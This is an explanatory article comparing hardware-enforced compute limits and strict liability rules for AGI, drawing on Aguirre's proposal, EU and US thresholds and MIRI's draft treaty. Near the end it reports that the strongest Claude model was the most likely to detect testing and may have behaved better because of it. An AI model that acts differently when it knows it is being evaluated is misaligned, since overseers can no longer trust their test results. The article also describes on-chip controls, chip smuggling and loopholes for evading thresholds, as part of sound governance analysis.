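# Hardware-Enforced Limits on AI Compute and Liability Rules for Autonomous General AI

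## Two ways to restrain highly capable AI

Compute limits and strict liability are two legal instruments for restraining highly capable artificial intelligence (AI). A compute limit is a legal cap on how much computation a developer may use to train or run an AI system, and chip makers can build part of the enforcement into their chips. Strict liability requires whoever builds or operates a system to pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Each has its own literature, the first in hardware security and the second in tort law, which covers compensation for injuries.

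*How to not build AGI*, the eighth chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), combines the two approaches in a single plan. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks; Aguirre uses it for systems that can also act without much supervision. Superintelligence refers to systems that outperform whole human institutions at nearly all intellectual work. Aguirre wants governments to ban superintelligence and to make mistakes with AGI so expensive that companies hold back from building it until they can control it.

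### Chips, training and inference

The leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a guess at the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During a training run, a computer feeds the network text from books and web pages, compares each guess with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve such guesses. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops and keeps the weights. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference.

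Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. An AI chip is a processor that can do a huge number of these operations at once and pass the results quickly to the chips around it. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when Aguirre was writing, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. A single H100 chip running at full speed would need more than 600 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand could in principle finish in a little over three weeks if they exchanged results fast enough to work as one machine. This is why developers put thousands of chips in one place and link them with very fast connections.

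Inference takes little computation per token but a great deal in total when many people use a model. According to leaked figures that Aguirre quotes, GPT-4 used about 560 trillion FLOP per token, so its training took as much computation as generating some 36 billion tokens. A hundred million people requesting 360 tokens each, perhaps two or three paragraphs, would require the same amount. Inference therefore occupies a large share of the chips at companies with very large numbers of users, and a rule that covered only training would not apply to that share.

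### Why chips are a point of control

Governments could in principle regulate the data, algorithms, trained weights or chips used in AI. The first three are information, so anyone who holds a copy can make another at almost no cost, send it abroad in minutes and alter it at will. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and its maker can decline to sell it.

Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Twenty thousand H100s, with the machines that house them, draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so they need a large building, a grid connection and permits. An owner could still put the building underground or inside a factory, and an inspector who found it still wouldn't know what the chips were computing. But it is comparatively easy to work out the most computation they can have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours they run. Chips are also expensive.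 *Keep the Future Human* puts the price of a hundred of Nvidia's B200s at about $5 million. Few firms make them, at least for now, so a government that wanted to bind the whole industry could start with a handful of companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and Nvidia, AMD and Google are among the few companies that design hardware around them.

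Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He considers chips easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them. Many phones already have such locks. A chip inside the phone holds a secret cryptographic key, blocks any operating system the maker hasn't approved, and makes the phone useless to a thief once the owner reports it stolen. An AI chip with its own key could sign a report of the work it had done, or stop when a signed permission expired. Functions like these are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms.

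### Negligence, strict liability, and joint and several liability

A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The usual rule for accidents is negligence, which has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a driver glances at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The driver owed other road users a duty to take reasonable care and breached it by looking at the phone. The breach caused the collision, since an attentive driver would have stopped, and the broken leg is the damage. If the driver had instead been watching the road and the cyclist had shot out from behind a van, the driver would not have breached the duty, and the cyclist would have borne the loss.

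Strict liability removes the need to prove a breach. Someone who keeps a tiger behind a double fence and checks the lock every night still pays if the tiger gets out and mauls a neighbour. The neighbour has to prove only that the tiger caused the injuries and what they cost. American courts apply the same rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which remain seriously risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. *Keep the Future Human* cites the transport of hazardous materials, such as explosives, gasoline and radioactive waste, as its precedent.

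Joint and several liability determines who pays when more than one party is responsible. Suppose two careless drivers collide and one of the cars hits a pedestrian, causing $100,000 in injuries. The court puts 80 per cent of the blame on a driver who is bankrupt and 20 per cent on a driver who is insured. If each owes only their own share, the pedestrian collects $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the full $100,000 from the insured driver, who may then try to recover $80,000 from the bankrupt one. This moves the risk that one wrongdoer cannot pay from the victim to the other wrongdoer. Aguirre thinks this suits AI because many companies may contribute to one system, with one training the model, another adapting it and a third hosting it.

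### Aguirre's four measures

The plan begins with compute accounting. A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would write a detailed method for adding up the computation used to train and operate a model. Developers of large models would then report their totals to a public agency, at first as good-faith quarterly estimates. The requirements would later tighten until each model output carried a cryptographically signed statement of the FLOP behind it.

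The compute limits are based on those numbers. Countries that host AI systems would legally cap the total computation behind a model's output, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate at which a model may run, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The liability rule applies to systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. Legislation would impose strict, joint and several liability on those who build, provide or host such a system, but not on its end users. *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* add personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by meeting the conditions of a safe harbour. A system qualifies if it is weak, narrow or passive, if its developer can guarantee that it is safe and controllable, or if it used little compute.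 For most of these conditions, the developer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and an agency or accredited auditor must approve it. For the compute condition, credible estimates of the total compute used are enough. Judges could also order a halt to training or inference that endangers the public.

Last comes safety regulation in tiers, with a licensing agency much like those for aviation and medicines. The duties grow with the number of the three properties that a system has in strong form:

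| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus requirements such as a permanent off-switch and robustness to malicious use |
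| RT-4 | Above either compute limit | Ban, until countries agree to lift the limit | Same ban |

Aguirre also describes one way the limits could come into force. The US executive branch would ask companies based in the country, doing business there or using chips made there to stop any training run that might exceed the limit, and would tell other governments that the pause might end if they did not follow. Within about a year, developers would have to register large training runs, and big clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, to keep computing. The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Eventually the chips would report directly to the new agency,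 which could lower the limit as algorithms improved or raise it if strong safety guarantees became available.

### Limits for superintelligence, liability for AGI

The division of labour follows from a distinction that *Keep the Future Human* draws between AI that governments must prohibit and AI that they must manage. A prohibition needs a precise definition and a practical way to check compliance. It must also be international, because developers can avoid a local ban by moving. Although nobody has a precise definition of superintelligence, a limit can be set precisely in FLOP, and Aguirre believes that a hard cap of this kind can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He adds that at least China and the United States must each decide, for its own reasons, not to build such systems. The agreement is then meant to assure each country that the other is complying.

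AGI is harder to restrain with a compute limit, because people do not agree on when a system counts as AGI, and the limit would have to be quite low to rule out every system powerful enough to cause serious disruption. Aguirre therefore relies on liability to restrain AGI below the limit in the short run, and on regulation in the long run. He starts with liability because it can take effect sooner. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force, whereas AI developers are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature need only clarify and raise the standard for the most dangerous systems.

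A company that expects to pay for any harm, and whose directors are also exposed to liability, can lower its risk in two ways. It can build something that lacks one of the three properties, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or it can prove that a system with all three is safe. Aguirre expects, and hopes, that most companies would not develop full AGI until they could prove it safe. He sees this arrangement as temporary, and writes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" to the public. Once regulation exists, complying with it would become the safe harbour.

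### From the 2023 essay to the chip reports

Aguirre's November 2023 essay was mainly a case for compute limits. Aguirre argued that humanity should not train AI that outperforms people across the board, and placed the "Gate" that should stay closed at roughly the level of GPT-4. The international agency in that proposal could already refuse to let a computer run further blocks of computation. In the 2025 essay, Aguirre set the starting limit on training at about fifty times the estimated compute used for GPT-4, which was more than developers had used to train any system by then. Aguirre combined this limit with the liability regime and the tiers of regulation.

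Around the time of the first essay, governance functions in chips also entered the Washington policy debate through the US export controls on AI chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" and sketched a security module that would block an AI chip from operating without up-to-date software and, where required, a valid licence. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate security for the module, and called for a working group under NIST to get such mechanisms into every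 export-controlled data-centre chip.

Ten days later, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales, Smith et al., 2024), a RAND Corporation working paper, described two mechanisms for limiting the use of American-designed chips and analysed how attackers might defeat them. In the *Wired* article *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Fist told Knight (2024) that chips could prevent a developer from deploying a model until it had passed a particular safety evaluation.

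The think tanks' immediate concern was smuggling. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri returned to it in December 2024 in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. They recount how a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Aguirre drew on the CNAS and RAND reports for the 2025 essay, noting that they concerned one country constraining others, while his own limit would bind everyone.

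## What a compute limit counts

A compute limit, whether in total FLOP or in FLOP/s, is a cap that a developer may not exceed. Most laws that mention FLOP instead set a threshold, which a developer may exceed if it takes on extra duties such as filing reports. Export controls restrict the sale of chips based on their speed, regardless of what the buyer plans to compute. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves do not prevent a restricted buyer from combining many slower chips or renting fast ones through a cloud service.

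In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, along with lower thresholds for other rules. Developers would have to report the computation behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Only systems at least ten times below the limits could qualify for the low-compute safe harbour.

### How far back to count

The FLOP in one training run are easy to add up, but the run may have started from an older model and used data written by a third, so a limit needs a rule for how far back to count. Aguirre's rule uses the *compute causal graph* of an output, which is the set of all computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. In doubtful cases, the developer must assume that an earlier computation mattered. If some of the input came from another AI system, the graph also includes the computations behind that input, and it continues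 backwards until a point where a human made a significant change.

The Keep the Future Human appendix then defines three quantities:

- **Training compute** is the total computation in the causal graph of a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- **Output compute** is the total in the causal graph of a single output. It includes the training compute of every network involved.
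- **Inference compute rate** is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one.

Suppose a model with a training compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP drafts a report, and a separately trained model with a training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP corrects it. The corrected report has an output compute of just over 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly all of it from training. The inference compute rate excludes training, since the models do not need retraining between outputs.

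Aguirre's main text applies the 10²⁷ FLOP limit to the total compute behind any model output, but the appendix's example implementation applies it only to training compute. The two versions are almost equivalent for a chatbot's reply but differ greatly for an agent that works for months from its own notes. An agent running at the speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would use 10²⁷ FLOP on inference alone in 116 days. Under the main text's wording, it would have to stop by then unless a human substantially rewrote its notes, whereas the appendix's version would let it continue indefinitely.

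### Figures in law and in other proposals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite appeals from experts and EU governments. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in late July.

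US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. According to Ansari, it also covered cloud companies hosting clusters that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had network links above 100 gigabits a second. Aguirre's speed limit is also 10²⁰ operations a second, but it applies to the computation behind a model's outputs rather than to a cluster's capacity. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

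California then passed SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA). Their developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. By January 2027 and every year after, a state department must advise on whether this definition is still appropriate.

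All of these are thresholds rather than hard limits. Besides Aguirre's, another hard limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train finished models, including any that predate the treaty.

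These limits would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose them because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. They also expect better algorithms to make a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable by the time any treaty took effect. Aguirre sets a much higher limit and leaves AGI to liability and regulation, whereas MIRI wants to stop progress before AI can automate AI research.

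A compute threshold has to be revised over time, whatever figure it starts at. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest an expert panel that could use a set of broad capability tests to adjust the threshold when a new model matches an old score with less computation. They don't specify the tests, and they want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

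### How many chips, for how long

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the top speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the run actually achieves. An H100 has a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s when it multiplies 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves about 40 per cent of that, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second and 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹. They reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 25 million seconds, or 289 days. The same cluster would reach the lower figures much sooner:

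| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 4 minutes |
| MIRI's draft treaty, further training of a finished model | 10²³ | Ban | 42 minutes |
| MIRI's draft treaty, any training | 10²⁴ | Ban | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties | 3 days |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10²⁵ | Report to an agency | 3 days |
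| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Report to the government | 29 days |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publication and incident reports | 29 days |
| Aguirre, limit | 10²⁷ | Ban | 289 days |

The time Nvidia's newer B200 chips would take to reach 10²⁷ FLOP depends on the number format. For 16-bit numbers, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them would take about 130 days at the same efficiency. Aguirre counts one B200 as ten H100s for inference, a ratio that makes sense only if the B200 uses much shorter numbers, which it can multiply faster. A developer who could train at that speed with 100,000 B200s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days.

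A limit therefore has to specify whether multiplying short numbers counts as much as multiplying long ones. The European Commission counts all operations equally. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, so nobody can lower the total by switching to shorter numbers. Under both rules, a developer who moves to a faster, less precise format uses up the allowance sooner. Aguirre does not specify a format.

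About 100,000 H100s running one system at full speed would reach the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. By Aguirre's figures, so would 10,000 B200s, which would cost around $500 million. If the limit counted useful operations instead of top speed, the H100 cluster could be two and a half times as large.

MIRI's draft also limits hardware directly, by requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) prices at roughly $500,000, to move into a monitored facility. This is meant to make illegal training runs on unmonitored hardware too slow to be practical. It works well against training a new model, since 16 H100s at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft is much weaker against someone who wants to improve a model that is already capable, because the same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training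 of an existing model, in about six months.

### Models made from other models

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually to specialise it. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁶. Aguirre adds the two, so the fine-tuned model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the limit. Under this rule, nobody could legally fine-tune a model already trained up to the limit.

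EU law is more lenient toward the second company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the second company used 22 per cent. The original developer gets no such allowance because any later training it does counts as part of the same model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Rules like these can be a sensible way to decide who files paperwork, but in a hard limit, the one-third rule would let a chain of companies each add 30 per cent without anyone having to answer for the total.

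Compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less training. Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generating the student's training data took 3 × 10²⁴, and training the student took 2 × 10²⁴. Aguirre counts all three, for a total of 2.5 × 10²⁵. The European Commission leaves out the teacher's training, so its total of 5 × 10²⁴ is under the EU threshold.

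Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, agree with Aguirre on this point. The first of their seven principles for accounting standards is to count all the cost and compute that go into producing the final system. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made partly by distilling its stronger R1 model. V3's often-quoted $6 million budget leaves out the compute used to make R1. Casper and colleagues credit the Commission's June 2025 draft guidelines with counting the compute used to train teacher models such as R1, but the final version, a month later, lets developers leave it out.

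Synthetic data, or AI-generated training material, raises the same question on a larger scale. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. It exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, openly available resources. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released within about the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-trained model and then leave out the compute used to train it.

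Aguirre does not exempt public data, so the causal graph, taken literally, grows very large. A model trained on a recent copy of the web learns partly from text that earlier models wrote, and their training belongs in its graph wherever no human significantly changed that text. MIRI estimates that there were about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. Together, these used at least 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a third of the limit. Few developers could say which of those models had contributed. Some exemption like the Commission's therefore seems unavoidable.

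Aguirre treats discarded trial runs leniently. If a company trains ten models with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each and a human picks the best, Aguirre counts only the chosen model, which is within the limit. Casper and colleagues would count the whole project, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because they think excluding discarded branches would encourage developers to hide work in them. The Commission excludes failed experiments whose only contribution is what people learned from them.

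Aguirre's exemption depends on human judgement, but it is unclear how much is enough. If a program compares the ten models and keeps the one with the best test scores, the nine rejected models affected the outcome and belong in the causal graph. If an engineer then glances at the scores and approves the program's choice, it is unclear under the rule whether those nine still belong there.

### Many users and many agents

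Suppose a company runs a chatbot on 200,000 H100s, in 25,000 servers of eight chips each. Each server holds a complete copy of the model and answers its own users. One server runs at about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1/12,500 of Aguirre's speed limit, but all the servers together run at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, twice the limit.

Aguirre's definition and the shortcut for applying it give opposite results for this service. The shortcut takes the inference compute rate to be roughly the speed of the whole cluster, which would make the service illegal. Under the definition, each conversation has its own series of outputs, because one stranger's answer does not depend on another's, so the service is far below the limit. The definition is probably the better guide, since Aguirre describes the limit as applying to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software". A standard would have to make this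 explicit, or it could ban ordinary chatbots because many people use them.

Now suppose the company uses the same servers and model to run 25,000 agents that write software together, reading and building on one another's code. One agent's result can change what the others do, so their computations belong to a single causal graph and their rates are added together. The total is 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which puts the system over the limit.

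In practice the connections may be looser. Agents might read the same public code without ever exchanging messages, or a manager might read each team's summary and pass on instructions. The manager presumably cuts the graph by rewriting the plan, but not by forwarding it unread. The time between outputs also matters. If a team computes at 10²¹ FLOP/s for 2.4 hours and delivers its only output at the end of a 24-hour day, its average rate is 10²⁰ FLOP/s, exactly at the limit. A standard would need to set a maximum averaging period.

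### Estimates and exemptions

Casper and colleagues cover only the development of a system, so their principles do not settle these questions about inference. They would have companies file itemised, auditable reports that justify every estimate and exemption. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer could stay under a single threshold by switching between machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computation, and human-written data, which is expensive but takes none. Regulators would revisit the thresholds and standards often, perhaps every three or six months.

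Casper and colleagues' most debatable exemption is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material out of the data or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, a developer close to a threshold would have a reason to skip such work. But training can make a model both safer and more useful, and they accept that the two effects are hard to separate. Under Aguirre's definition, which has no such exemption, refusal training counts because it changes the weights.

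Estimates are unavoidable because a developer often cannot know how much computation went into a service it bought. The European Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is tolerable when crossing the threshold only brings extra duties. Under Aguirre's limit, a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run that used 1.17 × 10²⁷, and regulators would have to decide whether the model was legal.

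A company may do basic research for years and use the results in several models. Casper and colleagues see no clean way to divide the computation used for that research among the models. They also do not settle whether two models that differ by a little fine-tuning should count as one.

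## Whether compute is a good stand-in for danger

A compute limit makes people safer only if compute tracks danger. The argument that it does goes like this:

1. More compute makes an AI system more capable.
2. A more capable system is more dangerous.
3. Governments can measure compute and withhold it.
4. So limiting compute limits danger.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. He still relies on it because an inspector can count it.

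### From compute to capability

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, data and weights. This is good evidence that more compute makes models more capable, but only while the training method stays the same, because a better method gets the same result from less compute.

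In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly AI methods improve. They used overlapping results to place models and tests on a single scale, because a test can't distinguish between models once they all pass it. They then compared how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same level, and estimated that the amount needed falls by a factor of roughly six each year.

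At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10²⁷ ÷ 6²) in two years. The table continues the calculation, again assuming that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 79,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 370 |
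| 4 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 61 |

The smuggler CNAS describes shipped 2,400 AI chips to China. If those were H100s, one such shipment would be enough two years from now to do a job that currently takes a very large data centre. By then, a developer who stayed exactly at Aguirre's limit could train a model as good as one that would take 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today.

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic. Many improvements work well only in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a design saves about 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone with 61 chips would miss part of the gain that Ho and colleagues measured. But their estimate predates 2026, and AI now does part of the research that produces better methods.

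In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He credits rapid progress in algorithms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so most of that year's Claude models fall below them. Kaplan also thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if nothing slowed its internal research. If he is right, Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, might never block any of that company's training runs.

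There may be exceptions, though. In the forum thread under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov wrote that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would put it over Aguirre's limit.

Anthropic's figure also covers a single training run. According to backslashN, it includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. Aguirre would add the compute used to produce any teacher model and any synthetic data. A Claude model could therefore exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by Aguirre's count but not by Anthropic's.

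### Capability from outside the training run

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could let a developer keep or improve a model's capabilities while staying under a training-compute threshold. Two of them, fine-tuning a finished model and using one model to train another, raise questions about how to count compute that the European Commission and Aguirre answer differently.

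Another is model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, copies its weights into a larger network, perhaps by duplicating some layers, and continues training. The larger network starts with much of what the small one learned. Suppose the small model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the further training took 6 × 10²⁵. The total, 1.4 × 10²⁶, is over California's threshold, but a rule that counted only the last run would miss more than half of it.

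These three loopholes exist because a law starts counting compute too late. Aguirre's causal graph goes back far enough to close them, provided the developer has kept records and reports them honestly.

Inference scaling is harder to deal with because the extra computation comes after training. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the answer that passes a check. At the leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token, a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take GPT-4 about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A threshold on training compute would not count any of this. Aguirre's limit on total compute would, but the attempts would add less than a three-thousandth to what GPT-4's training took. His speed limit would not prevent them either, since even running all thousand within a minute would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, just under the maximum.

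Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had not justified the particular thresholds they chose. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much more reliably than its abilities. Cleaner data, fine-tuning and access to tools can all improve a model with little extra training compute.

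Some of Hooker's evidence compares models by size. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But size is a poor guide to compute, because developers now train small models on far more text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. That comes to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama, which trained on some 15 trillion tokens, and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, which trained on 3.5 trillion. Falcon was about 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. The comparison still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the sizes suggest.

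Hooker criticized compute thresholds that trigger duties, and she suggested adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other signs of risk. Her objection is more serious for a hard limit, which would stop anyone from building a harmless model that exceeds it, while a reporting threshold would only make the developer file some unnecessary paperwork.

### From capability to danger

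A chess program can beat every human player without being a threat to anyone. Danger depends on what a system can do, whether it acts alone, who has access to it and what it tends to do. Aguirre's liability rule is therefore based on autonomy and generality as well as capability.

Some narrow systems are dangerous at a small scale. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A limit designed for large general models would not restrict a small model that helped someone design a pathogen.

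Anthropic's data complicate the link between compute and danger. Its researchers ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, on four models that had been through the same later stages of training. 机器之心 reports that models with stronger underlying models had lower scores, which are better. Haiku 5.5, the weakest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, at 2.67.

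Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. A stronger model can also do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves less often. The scores are a reason to doubt that every increase in capability adds risk, but they are only weak evidence that very capable systems are safe.

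### Whether a falling limit can work

As algorithms improve, governments have to find and withhold ever smaller amounts of compute. A government can find and withhold 79,000 chips, but it will struggle to do the same with 61. Counting compute is also less reliable in practice than in principle because, as Ansari points out, EU and US rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves.

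Regulators could lower the limit as algorithms improve, and Aguirre's plan allows for this. To keep up with sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, they would have to divide it by six every year, taking it from 10²⁷ FLOP to below MIRI's 10²⁴ in just under four years. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rule, and eventually some individuals. Aguirre concedes that faster hardware adds to the problem, because a rule based on computing power would come to cover ever smaller clusters and perhaps single chips. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient algorithms. This would address the cause, but such research is much harder to police than a data centre.

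Lower thresholds already meet resistance. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a 10²⁵ threshold for large developers, according to 机器之心. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the leading models used about a hundred times more compute than that and that the threshold could burden smaller developers, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). According to figures Kaplan gave four days later, most of that year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold. The concern about smaller developers remains, and it would be much greater with a ban than with a duty to report.

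Secret projects are a problem for any treaty. The forum user backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which proposed that developers publish their algorithmic advances and assumed that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less compute than Plan A assumed, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user in the thread concluded that a pause could not last as long. Nesov thinks that depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a copy would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 7,900 H100s running for a year, which is hard to hide, at least for now.

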